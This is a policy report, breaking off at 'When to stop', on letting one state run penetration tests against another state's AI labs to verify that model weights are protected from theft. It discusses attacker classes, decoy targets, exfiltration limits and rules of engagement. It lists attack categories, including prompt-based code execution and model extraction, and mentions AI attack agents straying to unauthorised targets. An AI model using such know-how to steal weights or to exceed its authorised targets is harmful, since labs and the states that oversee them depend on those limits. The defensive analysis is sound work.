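# Penetration tests run by a verifying state as evidence about AI lab security

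## What a verifier-run penetration test is and why a state would want one

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find out whether a break-in is possible. Companies and public agencies routinely order such tests on their own networks. In a verifier-run penetration test, the testers work for a foreign government. The test takes place under an agreement between two states to protect their most advanced AI models from theft. One of them, the verifying state, sends a team to attack an AI laboratory in the other, the host state, with the host's permission and under written rules that both accept. The verifying state hopes to learn how well the lab would resist a real thief.

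Suppose state A agrees to limit its own AI development, for instance by capping the size of its training runs, on condition that state B's labs keep their models safe from theft. A has good reason to insist on this, because a third government or a criminal group that copied a model from one of B's labs would not be bound by the agreement and could run the model without limits while A held back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which insecure development of some AI system makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Caution by one state alone could then put that state at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the danger. But A has no access to B's networks, so it has to rely on B's assurances and whatever its own intelligence services can find out.

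Theft would also undermine other parts of an agreement. Some rules on AI only work if inspectors can monitor every running copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one promising way to do this, which is to use strong security to keep the model inside a data centre and monitor the data centre closely. That monitoring would not cover a stolen copy running somewhere else.

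The thief would take the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why they are an attractive target. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and the owner cannot get the copy back. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the weights.

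RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding any particular copy of them has no value, so such a test makes sense only for models that developers keep closed. Even for those models, the test doesn't cover everything worth stealing. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, but its architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. State A could therefore satisfy itself that the weights are secure and still have reason to worry about theft of the ideas behind them.

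### Audits, inspections and tests

A state could check another's labs less aggressively by auditing documents such as security policies, access logs, certificates and staff training records. An audit shows what the lab has decided to do and what it has written down about doing it. The state could also send inspectors to see whether the security measures exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists two tasks for inspectors at a data centre, among others: counting chips and checking that the operator has put the required security protocols in place. A penetration test checks whether somebody determined to get past those measures can.

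The difference matters because a lab may protect its main store of weights very well and still lose them through a less secure copy elsewhere on its network. RAND stresses that such routes are often independent, so extra spending on defending one does not make up for a gap in another. A checklist covers the routes its writers thought of, but attackers may use others. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also says that its own lists of protective measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

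Inspection can be more thorough, though, because an inspector can go through the whole list, while testers usually follow a few paths. A team that gets in through a careless employee, for example, may learn nothing about the locks on the server room. The two methods work better together than either does alone, and RAND's recommendations for labs include both.

A red team imitates a particular attacker, usually with a set goal and without the defenders' knowledge. An ordinary penetration test can be looser, a search for as many flaws as time allows. A verifying state wants something closer to red-teaming, because it cares about a particular kind of attacker and a particular target, but "penetration test" is the broader term and covers both. A test succeeds if the testers reach the agreed target and fails if they don't, so a failed test is good news for the lab, or at least appears to be.

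States have been slow to accept even inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, got its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because companies feared for their trade secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the same worry about AI, that inspectors certifying how much computing power a data centre holds might learn by accident what security systems protect it. The purpose of a penetration test is to probe those systems, and a successful one gives a foreign government's team a working route into the lab.

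### The parties

In a verifier-run penetration test, the state that wants to know how secure a lab is also supplies the team that tests it. In the cases that matter most, that state is also one of the few capable of a serious theft, so the lab is opening itself to people it would normally try hardest to keep out.

The host state gives permission for the test, and the lab operates under its law, but the host is not automatically on the lab's side. RAND warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. Theft by the host's own agencies is a harder problem for a verifying state than theft by outsiders.

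The lab, often a private company, owns the models and would bear the damage if a test went wrong. It rarely owns everything its models depend on. Other firms may provide the cloud servers, software, network equipment and some of the staff, and RAND treats attacks through a lab's suppliers as a separate category. These firms also have other customers and may not have agreed to the test.

Criminal groups and third states, whose thefts the agreement exists to prevent, will keep trying to break in during the test. A real intruder may be inside the network at the same time as the testers, and a defender who notices something odd may not know which of them caused it.

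### Attacker classes and security levels

Calling a lab secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. RAND drew on interviews with some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and capabilities behind them. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and a lab at a given level should be able to stop attackers in the class with the same number. In the table, the figures for people, time and money in the top three classes follow *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on protecting AI models from tampering. The rest of the table is from RAND.

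| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Scale of one operation | Testing and review that RAND adds at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | Amateur attempt | SL1: internal reviews |
| OC2 | Professional individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority work | Moderate effort | SL2: compulsory outside reviews; schemes for finding and reporting flaws |
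| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced professionals, up to $1 million | SL3: continuous penetration testing; an elite outside team with access to design and code |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | About 100 people, about a year, up to $10 million | SL4: trial thefts of the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
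| OC5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years, up to about $1 billion | SL5: an active search for crucial flaws, including zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) |

An operation's staff and budget both grow tenfold from OC3 to OC4. From OC4 to OC5, staff grows tenfold again and the budget grows a hundredfold. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A state that already has a stock of tools and undisclosed flaws spends little to reuse them, so its operations can be much more capable than their budgets suggest.

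RAND is less confident about the top of the scale. It writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

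That disagreement is a fair argument for testing. If specialists cannot agree on whether a given set of measures would stop an attack, state A is unlikely to settle the question by reading state B's paperwork. Attempting a break-in would at least produce new evidence.

If the testers get into the lab's systems, they have proved a weakness that an attacker with the same means or better could also have used. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the lab could keep out the most capable attackers, because the testers may have had less time, money or luck than an OC5 operation would.

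RAND lists 38 attack methods for getting closer to the weights, and considers eight of them probably infeasible for OC3 and below but feasible for OC4 or OC5. An OC3 team could therefore try every attack within its ability without testing those eight. RAND also assumes that leading states have methods that security experts do not yet know about, which the list would not include.

### Where the idea stands

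Banerjee and Aarne come closest to a worked-out proposal, though theirs is domestic. They want the US government to organise attacks on American AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to get into training data stores, computing clusters and development systems, while private security firms would start with some level of access and try to corrupt a model. They split the work this way because few people know much about both breaking into networks and machine learning. A pilot would start with one or two large companies as volunteers, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could require developers to take part if they hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

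Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with sabotage and hidden loyalties in models, and treat theft as a side issue. But the first half of their exercise also applies to theft, because a thief has to get into the same infrastructure as a saboteur. They would classify the findings to keep adversaries from using them to plan attacks, and share only anonymised lessons among the companies. This works less well in a test between rivals, where the adversary produces the findings itself.

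The literature on verifying AI agreements between states treats lab security mostly as something labs ought to have. Scher and Thiergart list securing weights against theft among the work that must start early, but their verification methods are measures such as physical inspection, chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sketches a coalition led by the United States and China, likewise relies on tracking AI chips and checking their use.

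Baker and colleagues give the fullest scheme, with six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that record, for example, power consumption
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

These layers are meant to show what large clusters of chips are doing, not how well a lab guards its weights, and none of them is an attack that the other side has permitted. The last one comes close because it includes cyber intelligence, and a state may already be trying to get into its rival's labs without permission. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence work is more adversarial than the other layers, that third parties have trouble verifying it, and that its effectiveness is unclear. A permitted test would use much the same skills, but the host would know about it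 and both sides would have agreed beforehand what counts as a result. Baker and colleagues do recommend red-teaming by intelligence agencies and others, but to test the verification technology.

There seems to be no published proposal for one state to test another's AI labs in this way, and no public record of such a test between rival states. Any judgement of the idea must therefore rely on domestic and allied testing programmes, law, and explicit reasoning about probabilities.

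Outside scrutiny of AI companies grew in 2026, but for other purposes. In June the US president ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Monitoring model safety concerns how models behave, so an auditor could do it thoroughly without ever trying to steal a model.

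*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular exchange on advanced AI. The two governments could raise verifier-run penetration tests there. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The account of his remarks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention checks on lab security. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, even agreed red lines on matters such as model theft are more than the next phase of talks can deliver. If that is right, permission for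 one side to test the other's labs by attacking them is much further off.

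## Choosing the target, the starting access and the attacker to imitate

Two governments that agreed to such a test would have to decide what the testers try to reach, how much access they start with and which attacker they imitate. Tests that more closely resemble a real theft are usually riskier for the host, because they let the verifying state learn more and give it more chances to do damage.

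### The target

The most realistic target is the set of weights that the lab actually uses. If the testers extracted them, nobody could claim that the target was too easy. But the verifying state would then have a copy of the model, and the host could never be sure that the state had deleted every copy.

The testers could stop one step earlier and take only a small agreed sample, which the lab would compare with its own file. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief, though it warns that this may change as the field develops. A sample proves that the testers could read the file, but not that they could get the rest of it out, which is what much of the defence at the higher security levels is meant to prevent.

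At SL4, RAND wants labs to install hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected area around the weights. Its example limit is 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 11.5 gigabytes during a 12-week test. Testers often prove their success by capturing a flag, a harmless file or token that the defender has planted. A flag of a few kilobytes is far below the limit, so capturing one is weak evidence that a thief could steal the whole model.

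A decoy of realistic size deals with this, provided the lab stores it with the real weights, encrypts it in the same way and gives the same people access to it. The decoy should also be a working model rather than a file of random numbers, running on the lab's chips and answering queries, because RAND treats protecting weights in use as a separate task from protecting them in storage. One candidate is a model whose developer has already published the weights. Copying it would harm nobody, and the lab could run it like one of its own. If it is smaller than the lab's best model, the two sides could lower the data limit in proportion.

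Labs may already have decoys of another sort. From SL3 upwards, RAND suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sits on a poorly protected server and sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though many of the experts it consulted think honeypots don't work. Testers who stole one might believe they had succeeded. Both governments could hold a digital fingerprint of the agreed decoy before the test starts, to avoid an argument afterwards. Very few people at the lab should know which file it is, or the defenders will watch it more closely than the weights it stands in for.

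The two sides also have to decide where to put the decoy. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's own premises. A thief can steal the model from whichever setting is weakest. A single decoy in the best-guarded data centre would not test that setting, so it would be better to put a decoy in each.

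The safest target is a separate replica of the lab's system. Banerjee and Aarne choose this for the half of their exercise in which testers try to corrupt a model, because an attack on a real training run could permanently ruin the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. They would give the testers isolated computing clusters, copies of the training pipeline and representative saved versions of a model. They accept that this makes the test less realistic and say they are not confident that it is still realistic enough.

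The argument for testing replicas instead of live systems is weaker when the subject is theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. Testers on live systems can still crash servers that customers rely on, or leave open a hole that criminals find. But a replica is likely to lack the mistakes that matter most. RAND's experts estimated that an OC4 or OC5 operation against an average technology company with basic security would have a more than 80 per cent chance of being able to exploit an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data. A replica built for a test won't contain a copy that a researcher made on the live system and forgot.

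A decoy inside the live systems is therefore the best main target, and the real weights should be off limits. Replicas are still useful for techniques that destroy equipment, such as cutting open a security chip.

### The starting access

Testers can start outside the lab with only publicly available information. They can start from an assumed breach, where the lab gives them some access, such as an employee's account. Or, in white-box testing, the lab can give them its design documents and source code. RAND combines these options.

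At SL2, RAND asks only that an accredited outside organisation review and test the system before the lab considers it secure. At SL3, the outside team has to be good enough to simulate the relevant attacker. RAND suggests people who have a record of finding and exploiting flaws and have worked at places such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days. The team gets enough money for complicated attacks, sees the system's design and code, and receives employee credentials so that it can simulate an insider's attack. It can also ask for any other access or information that would let it test a different part of the system. RAND wants it to pay special attention to the interface through which staff use the weights and to the login system protecting it. Separate tests cover the buildings.

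This generosity makes sense because, according to RAND, a lab at SL3 must assume that attackers have access or abilities the lab did not expect. They may be insiders, hold zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. Testers cannot reproduce years of study in a few weeks, but the lab can give them much of what they would have learned from it.

SL4 adds people with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, continuing research into attacks on the weight interface, and a test of the physical protection around the weights. In another SL4 exercise, the team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. An automated version uses a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an internet address. If it ever succeeds, the isolation has failed. Such a program could keep running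 long after a foreign team had left, although the host would surely insist on writing and operating it itself.

RAND's only addition to red-teaming at SL5 is that a dedicated team should search for zero-days. It also recommends more independent layers of security at each level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Reviewers test every layer separately and count the system's security as having failed if any layer fails.

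That rule is hard to follow from outside, because a team that never gets past the first layer learns nothing about the other seven. The lab therefore has to let the team start behind each layer in turn. The results also need more detail than success or failure. Testers might break six of the eight layers and never reach the decoy. They would have missed the agreed target, but by RAND's rule the lab would have a serious problem.

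The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) covers the top level in more detail and, unlike RAND's lists, is meant to become a standard. The first draft, version 0.1, has ten families of security controls, which build on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft lists mainly what SL5 needs beyond existing baselines, and a lab would still need most of the controls in those baselines. The draft comes from a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

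A verifying state could use the draft as a list of claims to attack. If a lab says it has a certain control, the testers would try to get round it. But the draft is only version 0.1, which is too early to use as a standard that labs must meet. Like RAND, Thiergart thinks labs may need the government's help at this level. If the host's security agencies help to protect a lab, an attack on the lab is partly an attack on them, so the host may be much less willing to hand over the design documents.

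### Starting with the most access

Banerjee and Aarne suggest starting with a round in which the testers have full access to the system, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then taking these advantages away step by step in later rounds. The organisers can then see how much protection the defenders need to reliably detect and block the attack. The proposal concerns attempts to corrupt models, but it would work for theft too.

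Suppose the testers start on the server that holds the decoy, then try with an ordinary employee's account, and finally from outside. If they can't get the decoy out even from the server, the other two starting points matter less, at least for the routes they tried. If they succeed from the server and from the employee's account but fail from outside, the lab depends heavily on its outer defences and on the loyalty of its staff. A single attempt from outside would not have revealed that dependence.

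This order has a drawback when the testers come from a rival. If they read the design documents in the first round, their attack "from outside" in the third won't show what an attacker without that knowledge could do. Using a fresh team for each round would fix that, but it would divide an already small workforce. The host will probably also prefer the opposite order, with the documents coming last or never. It could reasonably argue that a foreign service that has studied the plans of its best-protected lab can use them for years.

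One compromise is to assign different rounds to different testers. A contractor acceptable to both sides could run the rounds that require documents and report only the results, while the verifying state's own people attack from outside.

### Which methods of attack a test can use

RAND groups its 38 attack methods into nine categories, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* uses the same grouping. Neither sorts the methods by whether a permitted test could include them, so the sorting in the table below is this report's judgement. A method counts as usable if the testers can carry it out on the lab's own systems with the lab's permission. It counts as simulation if the lab has to provide a stand-in, such as a spare device or a secret key. The excluded methods would harm or coerce people, corrupt the lab's management or interfere with companies outside the agreement.

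| Category and number of methods | Usable | Simulation only | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Known flaws that the lab has not repaired; known flaws with no full repair; individual zero-days | A large stock of zero-days | None |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; finding exposed passwords and keys; widening access already gained | None | None |
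| Undermining the access control system (4) | Weak encryption or login methods; flaws in the system's code | Deliberate backdoors; secret material on which a protocol depends | None |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings; less secure copies; less secure ways of logging in | None | None |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that cause a system to run code | Extracting a model through queries; training an imitation on its answers | Tampering with machine-learning suppliers |
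| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks that have no internet connection | Reading leaked signals, such as radio emissions; eavesdropping and wiretaps | None |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Reaching sensitive machines; leaving infected USB devices; defeating cameras and electronic locks | Getting at devices in homes or hotels; breaking open security hardware | Armed break-in; military takeover |
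| Supply chain attacks (3) | None | None | Tampering with services and equipment, with outside code, or with vendors that hold the lab's data |
| Human intelligence (5) | None | Placing a candidate in a job at the lab | Bribery; extortion; gaining leverage over the organisation; paying its leaders for access |
| Total (38) | 18 | 10 | 10 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Tricking staff counts as usable because RAND already expects labs at SL2 and above to send their employees fake phishing messages. Extracting a model through queries, or training an imitation on its answers, would give the verifying state something close to the model if it worked, so the testers should try these attacks on the decoy. To simulate a theft from an employee's hotel room, the lab can give the testers a laptop and let them continue from there.

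Fewer than half of the methods are fully usable in a test, and the excluded ones include some of the best that a powerful state has. RAND's experts scored each method by the chance that a single operation could carry it out and get closer to the weights. For an OC5 operation, all five forms of human intelligence received the top score, a chance above 80 per cent. Bribery and extortion scored 60 to 80 per cent even for an OC3 operation. These figures assume an average technology company with basic security, so they should be lower for a well-protected lab. Even so, a test without bribery omits a method that a serious thief would probably try.

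Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, combined such methods. According to press reports cited by RAND, the attackers first attacked five suppliers, and they set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device. A permitted test could include hardly any of this.

The lab can partly make up for excluding some methods of attack by giving the testers what those methods would have gained. For example, it can give them an employee's credentials, which are roughly what a bribed employee would hand over. To imitate a compromised supplier, the lab could install a component with a harmless, marked alteration and see whether its own checks find it. A test that starts with an employee's credentials shows what would happen if someone had recruited an employee, but not how hard it would be to recruit one or how soon colleagues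 would notice.

### How much effort the test can match

A large penetration test might use 20 testers for 12 weeks, or about 4.6 person-years (20 × 12/52). An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over two years uses 2,000 person-years, so the test would involve about 0.2 per cent as much labour.

RAND describes an OC3 operation as about ten experienced people working for several months. If that means six months, the operation takes five person-years of labour, almost the same as the test. An OC4 operation has about 100 people working for a year, more than 20 times the labour of the test. Matching OC4 within 12 weeks would take more than 430 testers, and matching OC5 would take nearly 8,700. No lab could host a team of either size, and the defenders would almost certainly notice it.

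The testers would also be outnumbered about five to one. RAND expects an SL4 lab to have a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attackers.

Counting person-years is crude, and it probably makes the test look closer to a real state operation than it is, because leading states reuse old tools. RAND gives the example of an attack on the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state already has one, the work that went into it won't appear in the staff count of the next operation.

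RAND's definition of OC5 includes infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. In one case RAND describes, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and obtained classified information from dozens of countries over many years. A count of the people on a single operation that used this access would leave out nearly all the work behind it. Testers from a leading state's own service could bring some of the same advantages, which would narrow the gap, but they might hold back their zero-days to avoid revealing them.

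Generous starting access makes up for some of the missing labour. Design documents can save the testers months of reconnaissance, and an employee's account saves them the work of stealing one. Time is harder to replace. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, because a compressed version can still work well and, for some designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The data limit at SL4 allows 5 per cent a year, so a thief could collect a tenth in two years without breaking it. In 12 weeks, the testers could collect only a little over 1 per cent.

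A patient thief can also wait for an opening, such as a new employee, a hurried software update or a careless move to another data centre. RAND cites research that most state-level intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Testers with a fixed end date see the lab only as it is during the weeks of the test.

The two sides should therefore name an attacker that the team can realistically imitate. Twenty people starting from outside can imitate an OC3 group fairly well, but they can imitate only part of an OC5 operation. For example, the lab could tell them to assume that two years of preparation have given them an administrator's account and a map of the network, and ask them to try to finish the theft. That would be a better use of 12 weeks than repeating early steps that a real state would have completed long before.

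### Who should attack

The verifying state's own intelligence service is the obvious choice to run a test of whether a leading state could steal the weights. It employs people whose job is this kind of theft, and it may have tools that no company can buy. The verifying state would also trust its report. However, this is the most dangerous option for the host, because everything the team learns goes to a state that is likely to try to steal the weights.

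In a joint team, people from the host would work alongside the foreign testers, and could watch for hidden software and intervene if something went wrong. This works well when the testers already have the design documents, because there is less left to hide. It works badly for simulating a realistic outside attack, because the visitors would be reluctant to use their best tools in front of people they might one day use them against, and the host's members could steer the work away from weak spots, even unintentionally.

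In principle, a neutral contractor would keep the lab's secrets from the rival. Banerjee and Aarne name Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits as possible testers for the machine-learning half of their domestic scheme, but Beijing would hardly see American organisations like these as neutral. It might accept a contractor from a third country as neutral, but that contractor would become an attractive target for spies because it would hold a description of the lab's weaknesses. It would also be hard to find a neutral contractor with the right skills, because the experience with foreign intelligence services that RAND wants at SL4 is most common among people who have worked for a government, and a team of former intelligence officers would raise the same doubts about neutrality.

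A contractor is therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether a lab does the basics well and how well its inner layers of security resist attack. To judge whether the lab could withstand OC4 or OC5 attackers, the verifying state will probably want its own people involved, with the contractor handling the documents as described above.

The limit of 20 people would matter much less if the verifying state used AI agents, meaning programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out an attack over many steps with little or no human help. The state could run hundreds of copies at once, day and night. Agents would be most useful for work that can be done in parallel, such as searching a large body of source code for flaws or checking thousands of machines for wrong settings.

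Evaluators can measure the skill of such an agent on simulated networks, called ranges. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests models on a range where the complete attack takes 32 steps. Unlike separate short puzzles, an attack this long tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has found and build on it. But a verifying state needs to know how secure a lab is, and a range measures only the agent's skill.

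Somebody designed the range so that a complete attack was possible, whereas a real lab may have no route for one, or several that nobody has mapped. In a real lab, the agent also has to work out which of many thousands of machines are worth attacking. A range contains real defenders only if the designers put them there. Without them, an agent can make a thousand noisy attempts without consequence, when the first few might have alerted a lab's security team. The organisers can also reset a range and let the agent try again. One success in ten runs is impressive there, but in a lab the nine failures could have given the attack away. Software also can't easily reproduce staff who might fall for a false telephone call, forgotten copies of the weights or unlocked doors.

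A cyber range is still useful for choosing the testers. An agent's failure to break into a lab is very weak evidence of the lab's security if the agent also performs poorly on the range, but stronger evidence if it performs well there. Planting flaws in the lab's own network would measure the agent's ability more directly.

Rivals using agents would also have to decide where to run them. If the verifying state runs them on its own computers, everything they access inside the lab passes through those computers. If it runs them in the host's territory, it exposes its model's weights to the host. A neutral data centre might solve both problems, but it would need very good security. Agents may also attack unauthorised targets, so human testers would have to supervise them closely, and the testers' time would again limit how much the test could cover.

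## Writing the rules of engagement

Before the test, the two governments must both sign a document recording what they have agreed about the target, the access and the team. Security testers call this document the rules of engagement. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) provide a template in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-115. They describe the rules as detailed limits, set before the test starts, that give the team authority to do certain things without asking again. The document gives the host a boundary to hold the visitors to, and it gives the visitors some protection if something breaks and the host blames them. Whether that authority has any legal force abroad is a separate question.

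The most developed models come from finance. Since 2014, British regulators have asked banks and similar firms to undergo tests under a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains who takes part, and its *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives the procedure. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for many large financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and mirrors the method and structure of TIBER-EU, an existing European testing framework. In all these schemes, specialists study who might attack the firm and how, then testers imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems.

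### Scope and permitted means

Scarfone and colleagues want the rules to list the systems that testers may attack and, in a separate "exclude list", those they may not. The lists should give network addresses and preferably names. Before starting, the testers should check that every public address they have been given belongs to the organisation. If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing.

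An AI lab that rents computers would need its cloud provider's signature. Without it, the provider's machines go on the exclude list of systems that testers may not attack, and if those machines hold the weights, few worthwhile targets may remain. The list protects bystanders and equipment the lab can't do without. But because a thief would ignore it, it probably reduces the test's realism more than any other clause does.

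The host also has reason to dislike an exclude list, since an inventory of its most delicate systems would be useful to a spy. Listing only what the testers may attack would avoid this, but the lab would write that list from its own records, which omit whatever it has forgotten, including stray copies of the weights. It would be better to put every system that the lab alone owns or rents in scope and keep the exclude list short. The testers could ask about any machine they can't identify, and the control group, the few people on both sides who know about the test, would have to answer within a day.

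The European Commission requires a bank to explain why it has left any critical function out of a test. A host should likewise have to explain each exclusion, and the final report should include the reasons. Otherwise a lab could exclude its weakest systems and then present the testers' failure to break in as evidence of strong security.

The rules also have to cover means. Under the EU regulation, the testers' plan lists the techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on tricking staff. The regulation bans five things outright:

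- destroying equipment without authorisation
- changing data or systems in an uncontrolled way
- deliberately interrupting critical functions
- adding out-of-scope systems without authorisation
- disclosing the results without authorisation

These bans make a test of theft only slightly less realistic, because a thief usually wants to stay unnoticed and has no reason to break things. But rivals would need more exact wording, since one side could call almost any change "controlled". Scarfone and colleagues advise testers and clients to state prohibitions unambiguously, for instance on whether testers may create or modify files. Rivals could also use the Bank of England's approach to destructive attacks, in which a firm can let testers reach a position from which they could do damage but make them stop there.

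When testers get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the EU regulation allows the control team to give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal network. The test plan describes the possible leg-ups in advance and sets deadlines for providing them. These deadlines matter between rivals because a host that took three weeks to hand over an employee's account would use up a quarter of a 12-week test. The report should include the date of each leg-up, because stealing a decoy model after receiving an administrator's account in week six is a different result from stealing it unaided.

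### Dates

The schemes give testers about three months for the attack, but the whole exercise takes much longer. The Bank of England puts the average CBEST project at 9 to 12 months.

| Stage | CBEST, typical length | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months from notification to submit the scope document |
| Study of likely attackers | About 10 weeks | Usually about 4 weeks |
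| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Closing reports | About 4 weeks | Testers report within 4 weeks and defenders within 10 |

The European Commission bases the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, and intends it to give testers enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach their targets. When the tester and host are rivals, the minimum also prevents the host from offering only a token two weeks. A fixed end date protects the lab from an endless campaign, but defenders who learn the date will know when they can relax.

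Advance notice is a bigger problem. A bank's managers may know about an EU test for six months or more before the attack begins. Scarfone and colleagues warn that staff sometimes tighten their systems for a test and restore the old settings afterwards, and they suggest giving users and administrators no notice. A foreign government can't arrive unannounced, but it can keep the start date secret. The two sides could agree on a one-year window and let the verifying state choose when to start. A 12-week test could then begin in any of 41 weeks (52 − 12 + 1) and still finish within the window. A lab that wanted to look unusually secure would have to keep up its special precautions nearly all year, which would make it somewhat more secure in practice.

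The clause would need an exception for times when a lab is moving its models to a new data centre or replacing its login system, because Scarfone and colleagues advise against testing while an organisation is changing its security. But a thief might choose exactly those times, so the host could block only a few weeks, say four a year, and would have to name them before the window opened.

### Who knows, and how the testers identify themselves

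The control group has most of the responsibility for running a CBEST test. It consists of a few senior people at the top of the firm's escalation chain for security alarms, plus usually one expert for each system under test. The firm needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. The group plans the test, manages its risks, keeps it secret and tells the regulator immediately if the secret gets out. The Bank of England also asks it to use a code name unrelated to the firm's name.

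The members are senior so that if the defenders spot the testers and report them up the chain, the report reaches somebody who knows about the test. In an EU test, the control team then contains the escalation and proposes a way to continue in secret, which the supervising officials must approve.

At an AI lab that gets help from its government, the alarm may go straight to a national security agency outside the lab's chain of command. A control group for a verifier-run test would therefore need an official who can stop that agency from reacting and an official in the verifying state who can call off the testers. Each extra member makes a leak more likely. As the European Commission points out, security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. Secrecy makes the test more realistic but less safe, because defenders who don't know about it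 may mistake it for a real attack.

Scarfone and colleagues suggest listing the addresses of the testers' machines so that administrators can tell the testers from criminals. In a secret test, only the control group should hold that list. If it leaked, the defenders could watch for those addresses, and a real intruder could try to pose as a tester. Testers who enter buildings should carry a signed form with a contact number to show to guards or the police. The form doesn't make the test easier, because the testers show it only after a guard has stopped them.

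The testers also need a way to show afterwards what they did. Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging the time, tool, command and addresses involved in every action, partly to answer accusations that testing caused a failure. A foreign team will not want to hand over that log while it is still attacking. It could instead give the control group a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. When the test ends, the team would hand over the logs and the host would check them against the fingerprints.

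This shows that the testers haven't rewritten their records, but it can't show that they recorded everything. A team that wanted to leave a hidden entrance for later would not log it. The host has to compare the testers' logs with its own records of network traffic and investigate whatever it can't match.

### When to stop

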